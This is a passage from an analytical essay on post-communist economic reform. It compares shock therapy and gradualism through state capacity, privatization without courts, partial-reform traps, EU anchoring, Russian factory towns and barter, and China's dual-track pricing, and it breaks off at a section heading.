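Joseph Stiglitz was a senior vice-president of the World Bank when he attacked the advice that the bank and other Western institutions had given. Stiglitz (2000), in *Whither Reform?*, blamed Russia's failures on a misunderstanding of the foundations of a market economy and of how reform works. Dabrowski, Gomulka and Rostowski (2000), three East European economists who had advised governments during the transition, list his theses in *Whence Reform?* to dispute them. By their account, Stiglitz wanted governments to regulate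 first, restructure firms next and privatize only when market institutions existed.

Stiglitz's main reason concerned businesses whose owners do not run them. A shopkeeper who owns and runs a shop does not have to rely on someone else to run it honestly, but a citizen who puts a voucher into a fund needs the fund to watch the managers and the managers to watch the workers, and any of them can cheat. Western countries took a long time to develop the laws and habits of trust that limit this cheating. He doubted that a parliament could produce them quickly, because officials would not properly enforce laws that clashed with people's existing norms.

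Grzegorz Kołodko, a Polish economist and later finance minister, worried that if a government destroyed the old institutions before it had new ones, the country would have neither a plan nor a market.

### When the state stopped working

Popov cared more about whether a government could enforce its rules than about which rules it had. Before the transition, communist governments collected about half of GDP in revenue. Most former Soviet republics then lost much of this revenue, and within several years their spending, adjusted for inflation, fell by half or more. They kept every programme running on part of the money instead of closing some and funding the rest properly, so schools, hospitals, courts and customs offices all decayed.

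Popov uses "ordinary government" to mean government spending other than defence, subsidies, investment and interest on debt. Adjusted for inflation, this spending fell by about two thirds in Russia during the transition. It grew by about a third in Poland between 1989 and the mid-1990s, and nearly doubled in China during its reforms. He also found that the shadow economy grew by about one point for each percentage point of GDP that governments lost in revenue. In a survey of firms in 69 countries, governments in the former Soviet Union had less credibility than those in sub-Saharan Africa.

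In Popov's later paper, *The holy trinity of transition*, each point of GDP lost in government revenue is associated with about 1 percent lower output in 1996, after allowing for starting conditions, inflation and war, so a 20-point fall would mean output about a fifth lower. Outside central Europe, only Belarus, Estonia, Uzbekistan and Vietnam avoided a marked fall in revenue as a share of GDP. Belarus, Estonia and Uzbekistan were also the three best performers in the former Soviet Union, although Estonia reformed fast and the other two slowly.

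These figures do not show that a weak state caused the slump, because a slump also reduces tax revenue. Popov measured revenue and output over roughly the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate. China's revenue share fell by more than half, which he attributes to a government that chose to collect less than it could. He may be right, but then a fall in revenue does not always indicate a weak state.

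The later paper adds a ratio, each country's score for the rule of law divided by its score for democracy. The ratio, inherited distortions and inflation together account for 83 percent of the differences between countries in how output changed. Popov concludes that early democracy did serious harm in countries without a firm rule of law. But dividing by the democracy score raises the ratio of every authoritarian state, including China and Vietnam, which grew fastest. His scores for the rule of law also cover 1989 to 1997, so the experts who set them could see which economies had collapsed.

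Even if Popov is right, his evidence supports only part of the case for putting institutions first. China, Vietnam and Uzbekistan had governments that people obeyed, but not the independent courts and regulators of a Western market economy. Popov dates the Soviet state's collapse from the late 1980s, so Russia's reformers had no working state to preserve when they took office.

### The reply

Sieroń answers the gradualists by quoting Jacek Rostowski, one of the three economists who replied to Stiglitz. Rostowski held that once firms stopped obeying the government, gradual reform was impossible and free prices were the quickest way to coordinate the economy again. This argument is strong for Russia in 1992 but weaker for a country whose officials could still enforce some controls.

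Sieroń also objects that markets are themselves institutions. By trading, people learn what others want and can supply, so nobody has to design a complete framework first. He cites Vernon Smith's laboratory experiments, in which markets worked with very few rules. But in a laboratory the experimenter ensures that buyers pay and sellers deliver. The experiments suggest that people can trade simple goods without elaborate regulation, but they offer little evidence about how to protect a voucher holder with a tiny stake in a factory.

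Roháč adds that many market rules cannot be written in advance. A law needs judges and lawyers who can apply it, and nobody knows which rules a complicated market will require until people start trading in it. He thinks governments should quickly change what they directly control, such as price controls and deficits, and let the rest develop. Klaus thought the only question was how long to delay other reforms while institutions were imperfect.

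Supporters of rapid reform also claim that the fast reformers built institutions sooner. Poland passed bankruptcy, insurance and anti-monopoly laws in 1990, then passed a securities law and opened a stock exchange in 1991. Sieroń cites work by Havrylyshyn and others showing that the central European and Baltic countries, which freed their markets quickly, also moved fastest on institutions.

Havrylyshyn's explanation is that leaders committed to free markets were also committed to institutions. If so, freeing prices faster under other leaders would not have produced better courts. The table gives two measures of how well the law worked, both from data that Hoff and Stiglitz (2004) collected in *After the Big Bang?*. One comes from a 1999 survey of firms, and the other from a panel of investment professionals who rated the rule of law for the Wall Street Journal.

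| Country | Firms not confident that the legal system would uphold their rights, 1999 | Investors' rating of the rule of law (10 = best) | GDP in 2000 (1989 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 23% | 8.5 | 83 |
| Poland | 25% | 8.7 | 127 |
| Hungary | 29% | 8.7 | 104 |
| Romania | 43% | 5.6 | 77 |
| Czech Republic | 55% | 8.3 | 98 |
| Lithuania | 65% | 7.2 | 65 |
| Russia | 73% | 3.7 | 63 |
| Moldova | 74% | 4.7 | 33 |

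The investors' ratings fit the claim about speed quite well, but the firms' answers fit it less well. Czech firms trusted their courts less than Romanian firms did, although the Czech Republic freed its markets years earlier, and Hungary, which reformed gradually, did about as well as Poland. Firms that had to use the courts probably knew more about them than investors abroad did, though their answers also reflect what they expected from a court.

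### Whether new owners would demand courts

Some reformers thought privatization would produce the missing institutions. Shleifer and Vishny wrote in 1998 that privatization creates owners, who then lobby the government for laws to protect their property. On this view, a country could privatize before it had those laws.

Hoff and Stiglitz built a model to find out when this would happen. They made the conditions favourable by assuming that nobody can buy private protection from the state or set up an oligarchy, and that the owners can have the rule of law if enough of them vote for it.

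1. Each person who controls a firm either builds it up or strips its assets. People differ in how much they can get by stripping.
2. Building pays much better if courts enforce contracts and property rights. People who build therefore support the rule of law. People who strip have no use for it, and it may get in their way.
3. The more people strip, the less likely the country is to get the rule of law.
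4. Each person decides alone, and treats everyone else's decision as given.

In their example, building yields 1 under the rule of law and 1/4 without it. Stripping yields an amount that differs from person to person and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share x of the owners strip, the rule of law arrives with probability (1 − x)², so a builder can expect

1/4 + 3/4 × (1 − x)².

Everyone who can get more by stripping than by building will strip. If nobody strips, the rule of law is certain, building yields 1, and nobody has a reason to change. But this outcome is fragile. Suppose 10 percent strip anyway. The chance of the rule of law falls to 81 percent and the return to building to 0.86, so the 14 percent who can get more by stripping now do so. That lowers the return to 0.80, so 20 percent strip.

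The process stops when two thirds of the owners are stripping assets. At that point building yields only 1/3, and the chance of getting the rule of law is one in nine. The average owner gets 5/9, though every owner could have had 1. No owner can fix this alone, because one vote hardly changes the chance of getting the rule of law.

The outcome depends heavily on what an honest firm can earn before the courts work. If building yields 0.4 instead of 0.25 without the rule of law, with the rest of the example unchanged, only a third of the owners end up stripping. If it yields 0.5 or more, stripping disappears. So a government that cannot yet provide good courts may still get owners to demand them if honest business is already fairly profitable.

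Hoff and Stiglitz think that several Russian policies had the opposite effect. Very high inflation wiped out savings, and then tight credit made investment expensive. Because asset strippers were free to move their gains to countries with good courts, they did not need good courts at home. Capital flight from Russia averaged about 5 percent of GDP a year between 1995 and 2001.

They also suggest that oil and minerals make asset stripping easier. Among 14 countries, firms in those with the largest fuel and mineral exports tended to trust the courts less. But Moldova had the smallest such exports and the least trust, and Hoff and Stiglitz say the sample is too small to settle the matter.

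The model shows how privatization could fail to create a demand for law, but it does not prove that this happened in Russia. Kraakman and colleagues, the lawyers who had supported mass privatization, provide more direct evidence. They report that managers and wealthy insiders successfully opposed stronger securities laws. Shleifer and Treisman argue that Russia was not unusual in its weak investor protection and corruption, which are typical of middle-income democracies. They compare Russia with the United States in the nineteenth century, but Hoff and Stiglitz reply that American courts at that time enforced contracts much better than Russian courts did.

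### Winners who wanted reform to stop

Supporters of rapid reform wanted to act before its losers could organize. *Winners Take All* (Hellman 1998) found that the people who had already gained from reform often stopped it from going further, and that the losers rarely did.

Voters did punish reformers, and reform governments lost office in six of the eleven countries that had reformed most. But the World Bank's reform scores for 1989 to 1994 show only two small declines, in Bulgaria and Slovakia. Campos and Horváth built their own scores and found reversals that the official ones miss, so reform was probably less steady than Hellman thought. Still, the countries where leaders were least secure reformed most. Poland had seven prime ministers between 1990 and 1997, while most of the slowest reformers kept the same president throughout.

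A half-reformed economy lets some people make very large profits. Where the state controlled the domestic price of oil but not its export, state managers could buy oil at the controlled price and sell it abroad at the world price. Managers could also take cheap state credit meant for production and lend it at market rates. Where prices were free but new firms could not enter the market, a monopolist could raise its prices without being undercut.

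Each further reform would remove one of these profits. The people who earn them support reform until the next step would cost them money, then try to block that step. They are few, each has a great deal at stake, and they have money to spend on politics, while the cost is spread thinly across everyone else.

Hellman sorted the countries that had avoided war into four groups by how far they had liberalized. In 1994, output was at 83 percent of its 1989 level in the most advanced group, 72 percent in the slowest, and 65 and 57 percent in the two in between. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, followed a similar pattern. It rose by 18 percent in the most advanced group, 30 percent in the slowest, and 43 and 53 percent in the middle groups.

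These are simple averages, and many of the partial reformers were former Soviet republics with worse starting conditions, so partial reform did not necessarily cause their deeper slumps. But we would expect this pattern if a country can get stuck halfway through reform. It also goes against Roland's argument that a partial reform cannot stall for long.

Hellman's finding supports the reformers' fear of partial reform, but it does not show that moving fast prevents partial reform. Even a fast reform leaves large gaps for a time, because banks, courts and competition take years to build. Russia's big bang left oil cheap at home and kept export controls on it, which made export permits very valuable.

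Hellman found that reform went further in countries with more political rights (a correlation of 0.78) and with broader governing coalitions (0.72). He suggests that governments which depend on many groups cannot easily serve a few rich ones. Causation may partly run the other way, or voters who wanted democracy may have wanted markets too. But this evidence does not support the usual remedy of shielding reformers from elections, and it is hard to reconcile with Popov's view that democracy came too early. Popov accepts that democracy and liberalization went together but disputes that output benefited.

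### The European Union as an anchor

Central European reformers had a source of institutions that did not depend on domestic owners. In 1993 the leaders of what became the European Union (EU) set out what a new member would need: stable institutions guaranteeing democracy, the rule of law and minority rights; a working market economy; and the ability to take on EU law, which ran to some 80,000 pages. Candidates could negotiate extra time to adopt some rules but could not change them.

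From 1998 on, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a yearly report on each candidate's progress. Negotiators worked through EU law chapter by chapter, and a country that failed to make progress had to wait. The EU left Slovakia out of the first round of talks because of how Vladimír Mečiar's government treated its opponents. A new coalition took office in 1998, the EU opened talks in 2000, and Slovakia joined in 2004 with seven other post-communist countries.

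Polish reformers knew their goal from the start. Sieroń quotes Bronisław Geremek, a Solidarity leader, who backed the Balcerowicz plan partly because Europe "had frankly no intention to wait for us".

Hoff and Stiglitz's example helps to explain why the prospect of EU membership might have mattered years before countries joined. Suppose owners believe there is a one-in-three chance that the EU will bring the rule of law however they vote. Building value then pays well enough that owners stop stripping assets. Even a moderate chance of the EU succeeding changes what owners do, and their choices make success more likely.

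The EU's effect is hard to measure because it offered membership to nearby, mostly richer countries, which might have built better institutions anyway. The offer also did not work quickly everywhere. In 1999 the Czech Republic and Lithuania were both candidates, but most of their firms still distrusted the courts. Estonia is the best evidence that the offer helped, since it had belonged to the Soviet Union and its firms trusted the courts more than Poland's did, but Lithuania had the same past and the same offer and did not get the same result.

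The EU lost much of its leverage once a country had joined. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and passed a new constitution the following year. The government lowered the retirement age of judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. The EU's court ruled against this in 2012, after the government had filled many of the posts.

In Poland, the Law and Justice party won the 2015 election. The president refused to swear in constitutional judges whom the previous parliament had elected. A 2017 law then let parliament choose most members of the council that nominates judges.

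The treaties allow the EU to suspend a member's voting rights only if all the other members agree that it has seriously violated the EU's basic values, so Hungary and Poland could each veto action against the other. Holding back money worked better. In 2022 EU governments froze about €6.3 billion meant for Hungary. The Commission released funds to Poland in 2024, after voters had replaced the government and the new one had promised to repair the courts.

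Hungary and Poland were among the countries whose firms trusted the courts most in 1999. Their later history is a problem for any plan that treats building institutions as a stage to complete before moving on, because a government with a large enough majority could still weaken the courts. Outside pressure worked best while the EU still had something to withhold.

### Which institutions were prerequisites

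The evidence is strongest that a government able to collect taxes and control the creation of money had to come first. Poland did well after freeing its prices without a stock exchange or a modern bankruptcy law, but it could hold down its deficit and its central bank's lending. Russia could do neither in 1992, and inflation ran out of control. Vietnam also freed prices quickly under a government that people obeyed. Free prices and small private businesses seem to need little more than a government of this kind.

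Large firms with many scattered owners need much more. Jeffrey Sachs, one of the best-known supporters of rapid reform, found with Clifford Zinnes and Yair Eilat in 2001 that privatization improved firms' results where the institutions around them were good. Roháč objects that they did not show that privatizing with bad institutions did serious harm. But even Dabrowski and colleagues, who reject most of Stiglitz's account, agree with him that nobody can quickly build long chains in which each person acts on behalf of the next.

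A government that waits for good courts has to run its large firms in the meantime, and it may run them badly. Poland limited the damage by keeping firms' budgets tight and exposing them to competition from imports. By the time it began mass privatization, its stock exchange had been open for about four years. Russia passed its main laws to protect shareholders in 1995 and 1996, when managers already controlled the firms, and it hardly enforced them.

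## Local conditions the blueprints left out

The reformers' lists included courts, tax offices and securities laws, though these came late. They left out many other things that shaped the results, because those existed only in particular countries or towns. Some supporters of rapid reform thought this hardly mattered. Iwasaki and Suzuki divide supporters of rapid reform into those who recommended a big bang whatever a country had inherited and those, including Klaus, who set conditions for it.

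### Towns that depended on one factory

Soviet planners built many mid-sized industrial cities around one or a few plants, and the plants provided many of the services that a town council provides elsewhere. *Firms and public service provision in Russia* (Haaparanta, Juurikkala and colleagues, 2003) reports that in 1992 firms owned 41 percent of all Russian housing and local governments owned 26 percent. About 70 percent of large and medium-sized firms offered medical care, and more than three quarters of the large ones had kindergartens.

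The standard programme was to stop subsidizing firms, let the unviable ones close, and count on workers to find other jobs. In a factory town, closing the factory could also shut down the clinic and the boilers that heated people's flats. Workers could not easily leave, because their employer owned their homes and their skills often suited only one plant. The town council could not easily take over the services either because, as IZA World of Labor's *One-company towns* explains, local governments there got much of their revenue from the same company.

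Pikalyovo, a town of 20,000 people about 250 kilometres east of Saint Petersburg, depends on a refinery that makes alumina, the raw material for aluminium. The refinery's technical director said in the Taipei Times (2015) that it supplied the town's heating and electricity, and that children went to work there after their studies. Pikalyovo was one of 319 such towns in Russia.

Poland was a poor guide to the effects of cutting off failing factories in Russia. Before the reforms, Russian industrial firms spent more than 20 percent of their wage bill on social services, compared with 6 percent in Poland, according to *Restructuring of Enterprise Social Assets in Russia* (Freinkman and Starodubrovskaya, 1996). A Russian government that copied Poland's programme therefore put far more social services at risk.

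The Russian government did see the problem. Its rules of 1992 and 1993 gave privatized firms six months to hand over their housing and most other social services to local governments. The transfer took years. By 1997 local governments had taken over about 80 percent of the housing and 76 percent of the kindergartens.

In 2003 Haaparanta and colleagues surveyed 404 medium-sized and large manufacturers and found that more than 90 percent still provided or supported at least one service. That figure overstates what remained, since the medical service was often just a first-aid room. Still, 56 percent owned or supported housing. Some firms chose to keep services to hold on to skilled workers.

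Heating was especially hard to reform. *Pipes, Wires, Soviet Modernity, and Neoliberalism* (Matveev, 2016) reviews Stephen Collier's book on two Russian industrial towns. A central boiler, often the factory's, sends hot water through kilometres of pipe to every flat. Residents cannot turn their heating down, so charging them for what they use would not lead them to use less. Officials would have to replace the equipment before they could create a market.

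Some towns still depend on such boilers. In January 2024, a pipe broke and the boiler house of an ammunition plant in Klimovsk, near Moscow, shut down. More than 20,000 people in 176 buildings lost their heating, according to The Bell's *Kremlin steps in as local heating systems collapse*. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that investigators accused a deputy mayor of misusing his authority by certifying that the boiler house was ready for use.

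### Barter and personal ties

Russia's reformers expected firms to compete or close once subsidies stopped, but many did neither. By 1998, more than half of the payments among industrial firms were in goods instead of money, according to *Beyond a Bailout* (Ickes and Gaddy, 1998). A government commission found that the largest companies paid only about 8 percent of their federal taxes in cash.

Ickes and Gaddy called this system the "virtual economy" and explained it with an imaginary factory. The factory uses 100 rubles' worth each of labour and gas to make goods that would sell for 100, so it destroys 100 rubles of value. But it prices the goods at 300. It gives a third of them to the gas company to pay for the gas, and the gas company passes them to the government as taxes. The factory gives the government another third to pay its own taxes, which in this example take all its profits.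 It can sell the last third for only 33 rubles, but it owes its workers 100.

| | On paper | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the factory's goods | 300 | 100 |
| Factory's profit | 100 | −100 |
| Taxes the government receives | 200 | 67 |
| Wages the workers receive | 100 | 33 |

Ickes and Gaddy argue that nobody in this system gains by admitting the truth. The factory would have to report a loss and might close, and the government would have to announce lower pensions. Demanding taxes in cash does not help either, because the same 33 rubles must then cover both taxes and wages. In the first three months of 1998, the Russian tax service collected about 5 billion rubles more in cash, and firms' unpaid wages rose by almost exactly as much.

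Gaddy (2008), in *Russia's Virtual Economy*, traces the system to relationships that factories had formed under planning. He calls these ties "relational capital". A director could modernize the factory or cultivate the suppliers and officials who would accept its goods at inflated prices. In Samara, the regional government accepted ten tons of chemicals from a plant in place of about $80,000 in taxes, then used them to settle its own debt to the federal unemployment fund. Auditors later found that the chemicals were toxic and worthless.

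These ties partly replaced the banks and courts that Russia lacked, but other explanations for barter depend less on the Soviet past. *Barter for Price Discrimination?* models sellers with market power who accept goods from some customers so that they can charge different customers different prices. In 1996 and 1997, Russia's gas and electricity monopolies did report taking as little as 15 to 20 percent of their revenue in cash.

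Russia let the ruble fall in August 1998 and then began to earn more from oil, and barter shrank within a few years. It would probably have lasted longer if personal ties had been the main cause, so a shortage of cash probably caused a large part of it.

### Mixed ownership in Hungary

Managers in Hungary created forms of ownership that nobody had planned. *Recombinant Property in East European Capitalism* (1996), by the sociologist David Stark, describes them. A large state firm would become a shareholding company, and many of its shares belonged to the state or to other firms and banks that the state partly owned. Its managers then moved workshops and machines into smaller companies. The parent firm kept a stake in each, and managers, other firms and private investors could own the rest. Such a workshop was hard to classify as public or private.

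Stark thought managers were spreading their risks. Nobody in the early 1990s knew whether profits, size or political connections would decide which firms survived, and a firm with several kinds of owner could appeal to any of these. But the debts often stayed with the parent firm, which could ask the state for help, so managers could also use the arrangement to take the good assets and leave taxpayers with the debts. Hungary sold many large firms to foreign companies as well, so its economy did not settle into mixed ownership. Its use shows how managers adapted when the rules were unclear, but is not strong evidence that it worked well.

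### Murrell and practical knowledge

The economist Peter Murrell argued that advocates of shock therapy saw existing institutions mainly as obstacles. The central claim of *What is Shock Therapy?* (Murrell 1993) is that people who have worked in an economy for years have practical knowledge that outsiders lack. They know, for example, which supplier will deliver on time and which official can solve a problem. They cannot write most of this down, and often they can use it only with colleagues who know the rest. If a government breaks up their organization, much of this knowledge becomes useless. Expert knowledge of how markets work, which Murrell calls "just one input into reform", does not replace it.

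He also thought a law would work badly if it contradicted what people already believed they owned. Many members of Solidarity saw workers' control of factories as a right they had won in the early 1980s. Lipton and Sachs wanted to take ownership rights away from the workers' councils before selling the firms. The large firms that did change hands in the first years did so through deals between the state, managers and workers.

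According to Murrell, even Poland's big bang reforms relied on old organizations. Banks that the communists had set up enforced the tight credit of 1990, and the old foreign trade corporations produced most of that year's export boom. Solidarity and the Catholic Church restrained protests. The finance minister changed little in his own ministry, and Poland put off its value added tax.

Russia's reformers introduced a value added tax immediately, although the International Monetary Fund recommends several years of preparation. In the first quarter of 1992, the tax brought in only half of what firms owed. Gaidar knew the risk and said, "We decided to put all our eggs in one basket." The reformers also knew little about the ministries they had taken over, and Murrell thinks they made the government's existing breakdown worse.

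Murrell's evidence suggests that Poland's fast reforms worked partly because competent organizations were there to carry them out. It gives weaker support to his own conclusion that shock therapy failed because society "took back" the reforms. By August 1991 the government had loosened credit and raised average tariffs from 5 to 18 percent, but the reversal was only partial. Prices stayed free, and the economy grew strongly for decades.

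Old organizations also preserved knowledge that reformers might want people to lose. Russian factory directors knew how to get subsidies and find buyers for overpriced goods, and used those skills to avoid changing. Anders Åslund, who advised the Russian government, doubted that Soviet-trained professionals had a place among the reformers.

Murrell proposed letting new private firms grow alongside the state sector, under different rules for a time. They would train people and earn money that could later help to reform the state firms. He shared the radicals' goal of capitalist markets but disagreed with them about how much the details of that goal should determine current policy. A government can therefore have the right goal and still make a mistake by immediately introducing the institutions that belong to it.

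### Popper's two kinds of engineering

Murrell, like McMillan, drew on Popper's contrast between utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society to fit an ideal, and piecemeal engineering, which removes a society's worst evils one at a time. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper preferred piecemeal engineering, partly because people can agree more easily on what is harming them than on an ideal, and partly because they can learn from each step.

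He also objected that leaders who change everything at once cannot tell which measure caused which result. A large reconstruction harms many people, and leaders who are sure of the goal are likely to dismiss their complaints. It also takes so long that people's ideals may change before it is finished.

Popper's distinction between piecemeal and utopian reform is separate from the one between fast and slow. Ending inflation removes a particular evil, so Poland could do it in a few months and still count as a piecemeal reformer in this respect. A slow plan can be utopian if nobody is allowed to revise its goal. Murrell considered shock therapy utopian because its advocates laid out a long sequence of interdependent reforms at the start.

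The reformers of 1989 could partly answer this criticism because they were copying existing societies, whereas Popper's utopians wanted one that nobody had seen. But Roland's objection still applies, because a working model in West Germany did not show how to reproduce it in a Russian factory town.

### Carothers on the assumption of democracy

In *The End of the Transition Paradigm* (2002), Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, criticized the officials and experts who ran programmes to promote democracy abroad for making a similar assumption about politics. They thought that any country leaving dictatorship was heading for democracy, and expected it to pass through an opening, a change of regime and a period of consolidation. They also thought that its wealth, history and ethnic divisions would matter little, and took it for granted that it had a working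 state.

Of the nearly 100 countries counted as "transitional" at the time, Carothers judged that fewer than 20 were clearly becoming well-functioning democracies. Most of the others were in what he called a grey zone. In some of them, parties took turns in office but governed badly, and most people lost interest in politics. In others, one group controlled the state and held elections it was very unlikely to lose.

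An analyst who assumes that a country is on its way to democracy will see each setback as a delay. Carothers wanted analysts to ask instead what was happening in the country's politics. The economic reform scores also measure progress toward a single destination.

Carothers counted Poland, Hungary and Estonia among the successful countries, so the assumption held in some of the places where the economic reforms also went well. Even there it was not reliable, because Hungary's government weakened the courts after 2010.

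### The Baltic reply

The Baltic states are the strongest evidence that a common template can work despite a Soviet inheritance. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had been part of the Soviet Union and shared its planners, currency and large factories, yet all three joined the EU in 2004 and had adopted the euro by 2015. According to Eurostat, their income per head rose from about a third of the EU average in the mid-1990s to between 70 and 90 percent in 2023. Poland also did well with a programme based largely on standard Western advice.

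Critics can answer that the Baltic states had favourable local conditions, since they had been independent market economies until 1940 and the EU offered them membership. Gaddy and Ickes (2016) make a similar point about eastern Europe. Russia had lived under planning for much longer than eastern Europe, had built the foundations of its industry under communism, and had lost its private farms, whereas most Polish farmland stayed in private hands.

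But this answer does not work everywhere. Moldova's economy did far worse than those of the Baltic states, though most of Moldova also came under Soviet rule in 1940. Moldova was poorer, fought a short war in 1992 and had no early prospect of joining the EU. Critics can always find a local difference to explain a result afterwards, so the argument is weak unless they say in advance which conditions matter.

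### How much local conditions explain

Popov's estimate of how much starting conditions mattered leaves out the practical knowledge and personal ties that Murrell and Gaddy had in mind, so it does not answer this question. Comparisons that hold either the policy or the inheritance roughly constant are more useful.

Every Russian town was under the same national rules for taking over services from firms, yet by 1997 some had taken over only 15 percent of these assets and others all of them. Local circumstances mattered a great deal, although the figures measure who ran the services, not how well the economy did.

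Freinkman and Starodubrovskaya compare former Soviet republics that inherited similar social services provided by firms but followed different policies. In Ukraine, firms could still count on soft credit and spent 4.6 percent of GDP on social services in 1994, as much as before the reforms. In Kyrgyzstan, where the government firmly stabilized the economy, firms shut down most of their services other than housing. Russia and Kazakhstan were in between. Policy made a large difference, but in Kyrgyzstan the standard policy ended most of these services without replacing them.

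Governments can also use local conditions as an excuse for delay, especially when people close to them profit from a half-reformed economy. One check is whether the government uses the time to remove the obstacle. In the mid-1990s Russian towns could charge firms a 1.5 percent tax on turnover, and firms could deduct what they spent on housing and social services. When a town took over a firm's housing, the firm lost that deduction, so the town got money to maintain the housing. Starodubrovskaya later gave this tax much of the credit for the transfers.

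## China's dual track and reform without a fixed end state

China's economy grew by about 9 percent a year from 1978 to 2000, and the number of people in absolute poverty fell from over 250 million to about 50 million, according to Yingyi Qian's *How Reform Worked in China* (2002). Qian stresses that China had followed little of the standard programme. It freed prices only partly at first, kept its large firms in state hands and remained a one-party state. Its leaders also had no agreed picture of the economy they were building, which makes China the closest case in the record to reform without a predefined target.

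### How the dual track worked

Under the dual track, the government kept the old plan quotas and prices and let firms sell output above the quota at market prices. Yingyi Qian explains why this could work without hurting anyone, drawing on a paper he wrote with Lawrence Lau and Gérard Roland.

Suppose a steel mill must sell the state 100 units at a plan price of 1 and may sell anything more on the market, where the price stays at 2. The first 100 units cost 90 in total to make, and the mill can make 40 more at 1.50 each. A toolmaker has the right to buy the 100 plan units at 1, and each is worth 1.60 to it.

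| | Mill's gain | Toolmaker's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Dual track | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Dual track, toolmaker may resell | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| All prices freed at once | 130 | 0 | 130 |

When the market track opens, the mill earns another 20 from its extra steel, and the toolmaker still gets its cheap supply. If the toolmaker is allowed to resell, it gains even more by selling its steel at 2 to someone who values it more. Freeing all prices at once produces the same total, but the mill gets all of it. The toolmaker cannot afford steel at 2, so it loses its 60 and may close.

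The low plan price works like a fixed payment of 100 from the mill to the toolmaker. The mill owes this whatever else it does, so when it decides whether to make one more unit, only the market price matters. A mill with very high costs could buy steel on the market and deliver that instead. Chinese farm households could meet their grain quotas this way.

The government needed no new information to do this, because its planning offices already enforced the quotas. But it had to leave the quotas mostly unchanged, since a mill has no reason to produce more if officials raise its quota whenever it does. Officials showed this restraint with grain. The state bought 47.8 million tons in 1978 and 50.5 million in 1988, while the harvest grew from 305 to 394 million tons. Planned coal deliveries rose from 329 to 427 million tons between 1981 and 1989, mainly because the state opened new mines, and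 coal sold outside the plan rose from 293 to 628 million.

The result that nobody loses applies to opening the market track, but when the government later closes the plan track, the toolmaker loses its cheap steel. In the model in *The Effects of Reforming the Chinese Dual-Track Price System*, raising the plan price and cutting the plan quantity makes state employees worse off and other people better off.

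### Trials and firms that nobody had planned

Household farming began in breach of the rules, when farmers in a village in Anhui province secretly divided the collective's land among their families. Their harvests were exceptional. According to *A Dynamic Model of Chinese Economic Gradualism via Marketisation* (Fu, Le Riche and colleagues, 2026), the government was promoting the system nationwide by 1981, and over 90 percent of farm households had adopted it by 1982.

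Rural industry grew in a similar way. Township and village enterprises were small firms owned by local governments. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader at the time, later said their growth had taken the leadership completely by surprise. By 1993 there were 1.5 million of these enterprises, with 52 million workers. Local government firms of all kinds produced 42 percent of the country's industrial output that year, while private firms produced less than 15 percent.

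A reformer with a textbook model in mind would probably have advised against these firms, since they were neither private nor under the control of the national plan. Yingyi Qian thinks they did well because China had no courts that could protect a private owner. The national government attacked private business in several political campaigns, but it needed local governments to keep order, build roads and run irrigation, so it had a reason to leave their firms alone. Local governments had a reason to help firms whose profits they could use, and in 1985 they spent about half of the after-tax profits on public services. When private business became safer, the firms lost some of their advantage, and local governments privatized many of them in the late 1990s.

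China also set up special economic zones, the first near Hong Kong, where foreign companies could invest under looser rules. Hong Kong investors eventually built more than 65,000 factories in the surrounding Pearl River Delta. But the zones cannot explain the early growth, because foreign investment was tiny throughout the 1980s.

The reforms were less deliberate than they can sound. In Finance & Development, McMillan describes a government that tried each reform on a small scale and expanded it if it worked. In an essay for the Cato Institute, Ronald Coase and Ning Wang argue, in effect, that Beijing started none of the most important changes. It tolerated private farms, village firms, city traders and the zones as long as they did not threaten the state sector or the party's power. On both accounts, the government adopted arrangements it had not designed.

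Trials can also mislead. Fu and colleagues model a planner who lets one sector produce for the market without knowing how productive that will be. If the early results are poor, the planner ends the trial and learns nothing more, so the country can stay with central planning even though markets might have served it better.

### A goal that changed along the way

In 1978 the Communist Party made economic development its main task, in place of class struggle. Chen Yun, who dominated economic policy for the next year or two, held that the plan must come first and the market second. In October 1984 the party adopted a broader economic reform decision, and from then on firms increasingly set their prices according to market conditions. In 1992 the party announced that its goal was a "socialist market economy". Jiang Zemin, the party leader, said that planning and markets did not distinguish socialism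 from capitalism, since either system could use both.

The official goal mostly followed what was already happening. By the time the party adopted the new phrase, producers were selling most goods at market prices. In 1992 and 1993 the government removed the remaining controls on grain, steel, coal and oil. Inflation rose sharply for a time, but China avoided anything like Russia's hyperinflation because so little still depended on the plan.

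Economists disagree about how open the goal of China's reforms was. Yingyi Qian compares reform to climbing a mountain whose peak is in view, where the hard part is finding a path up. He regards the village firms as a step toward the institutions of rich countries. Isabella Weber, an economist who interviewed many of the people involved, attributes a more radical view to the Chinese gradualists in *How China Escaped Shock Therapy* (2021). In her account, they thought they knew neither the path nor the final shape of the economy, and would have to work out both through research and experiment.

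Her account also shows that some Chinese reformers had a blueprint. The "package reformers" started from a target model, a market economy with flexible prices, and compared the existing system with it. Both groups wanted more markets and faster growth, and nobody in power was willing to reconsider one-party rule. The end state was therefore open for economic institutions but not for who governed.

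### Why partial reform failed in the Soviet Union

Mikhail Gorbachev also tried partial reform. From 1987 on, his government gave state firms more freedom and allowed private cooperatives, while most prices stayed fixed. The model by Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny described earlier helps explain why this went wrong.

Suppose a unit of steel is worth 3 to a state truck factory, which may pay only the plan price of 1. The same steel is worth only 1.50 to a cooperative, which may pay any price. If nobody enforces deliveries, the mill sells to the cooperative for 1.40, and the country loses 1.50 on each unit. Under the Chinese system, the mill had to deliver its quota to the truck factory first, and the factory could bid for more on the market. Plan deliveries did hold up, as the grain and coal figures show.

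The historian Adam Tooze's *How China Avoided Soviet-Style Collapse* describes Gorbachev's other difficulties, drawing on Chris Miller's research in the files of the Politburo, the party's top committee. Soviet experts studied China's reforms in detail and tried out enterprise reforms and development zones. But collective farms, large industrial firms and the armed forces blocked changes that threatened them. Gorbachev had trouble even finding out what the military spent. He tried to overcome the deadlock through economic growth, raising investment and subsidies, but this left people with far more money than there were goods to buy.

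These two accounts fit together, because in both, Soviet leaders could not make powerful organizations do what they asked. The accounts also weaken the idea that Russia simply chose the wrong strategy in 1992. By then it had already tried a version of gradual reform, and the state needed to enforce a dual track had largely broken down.

### Price gaps, inflation and 1989

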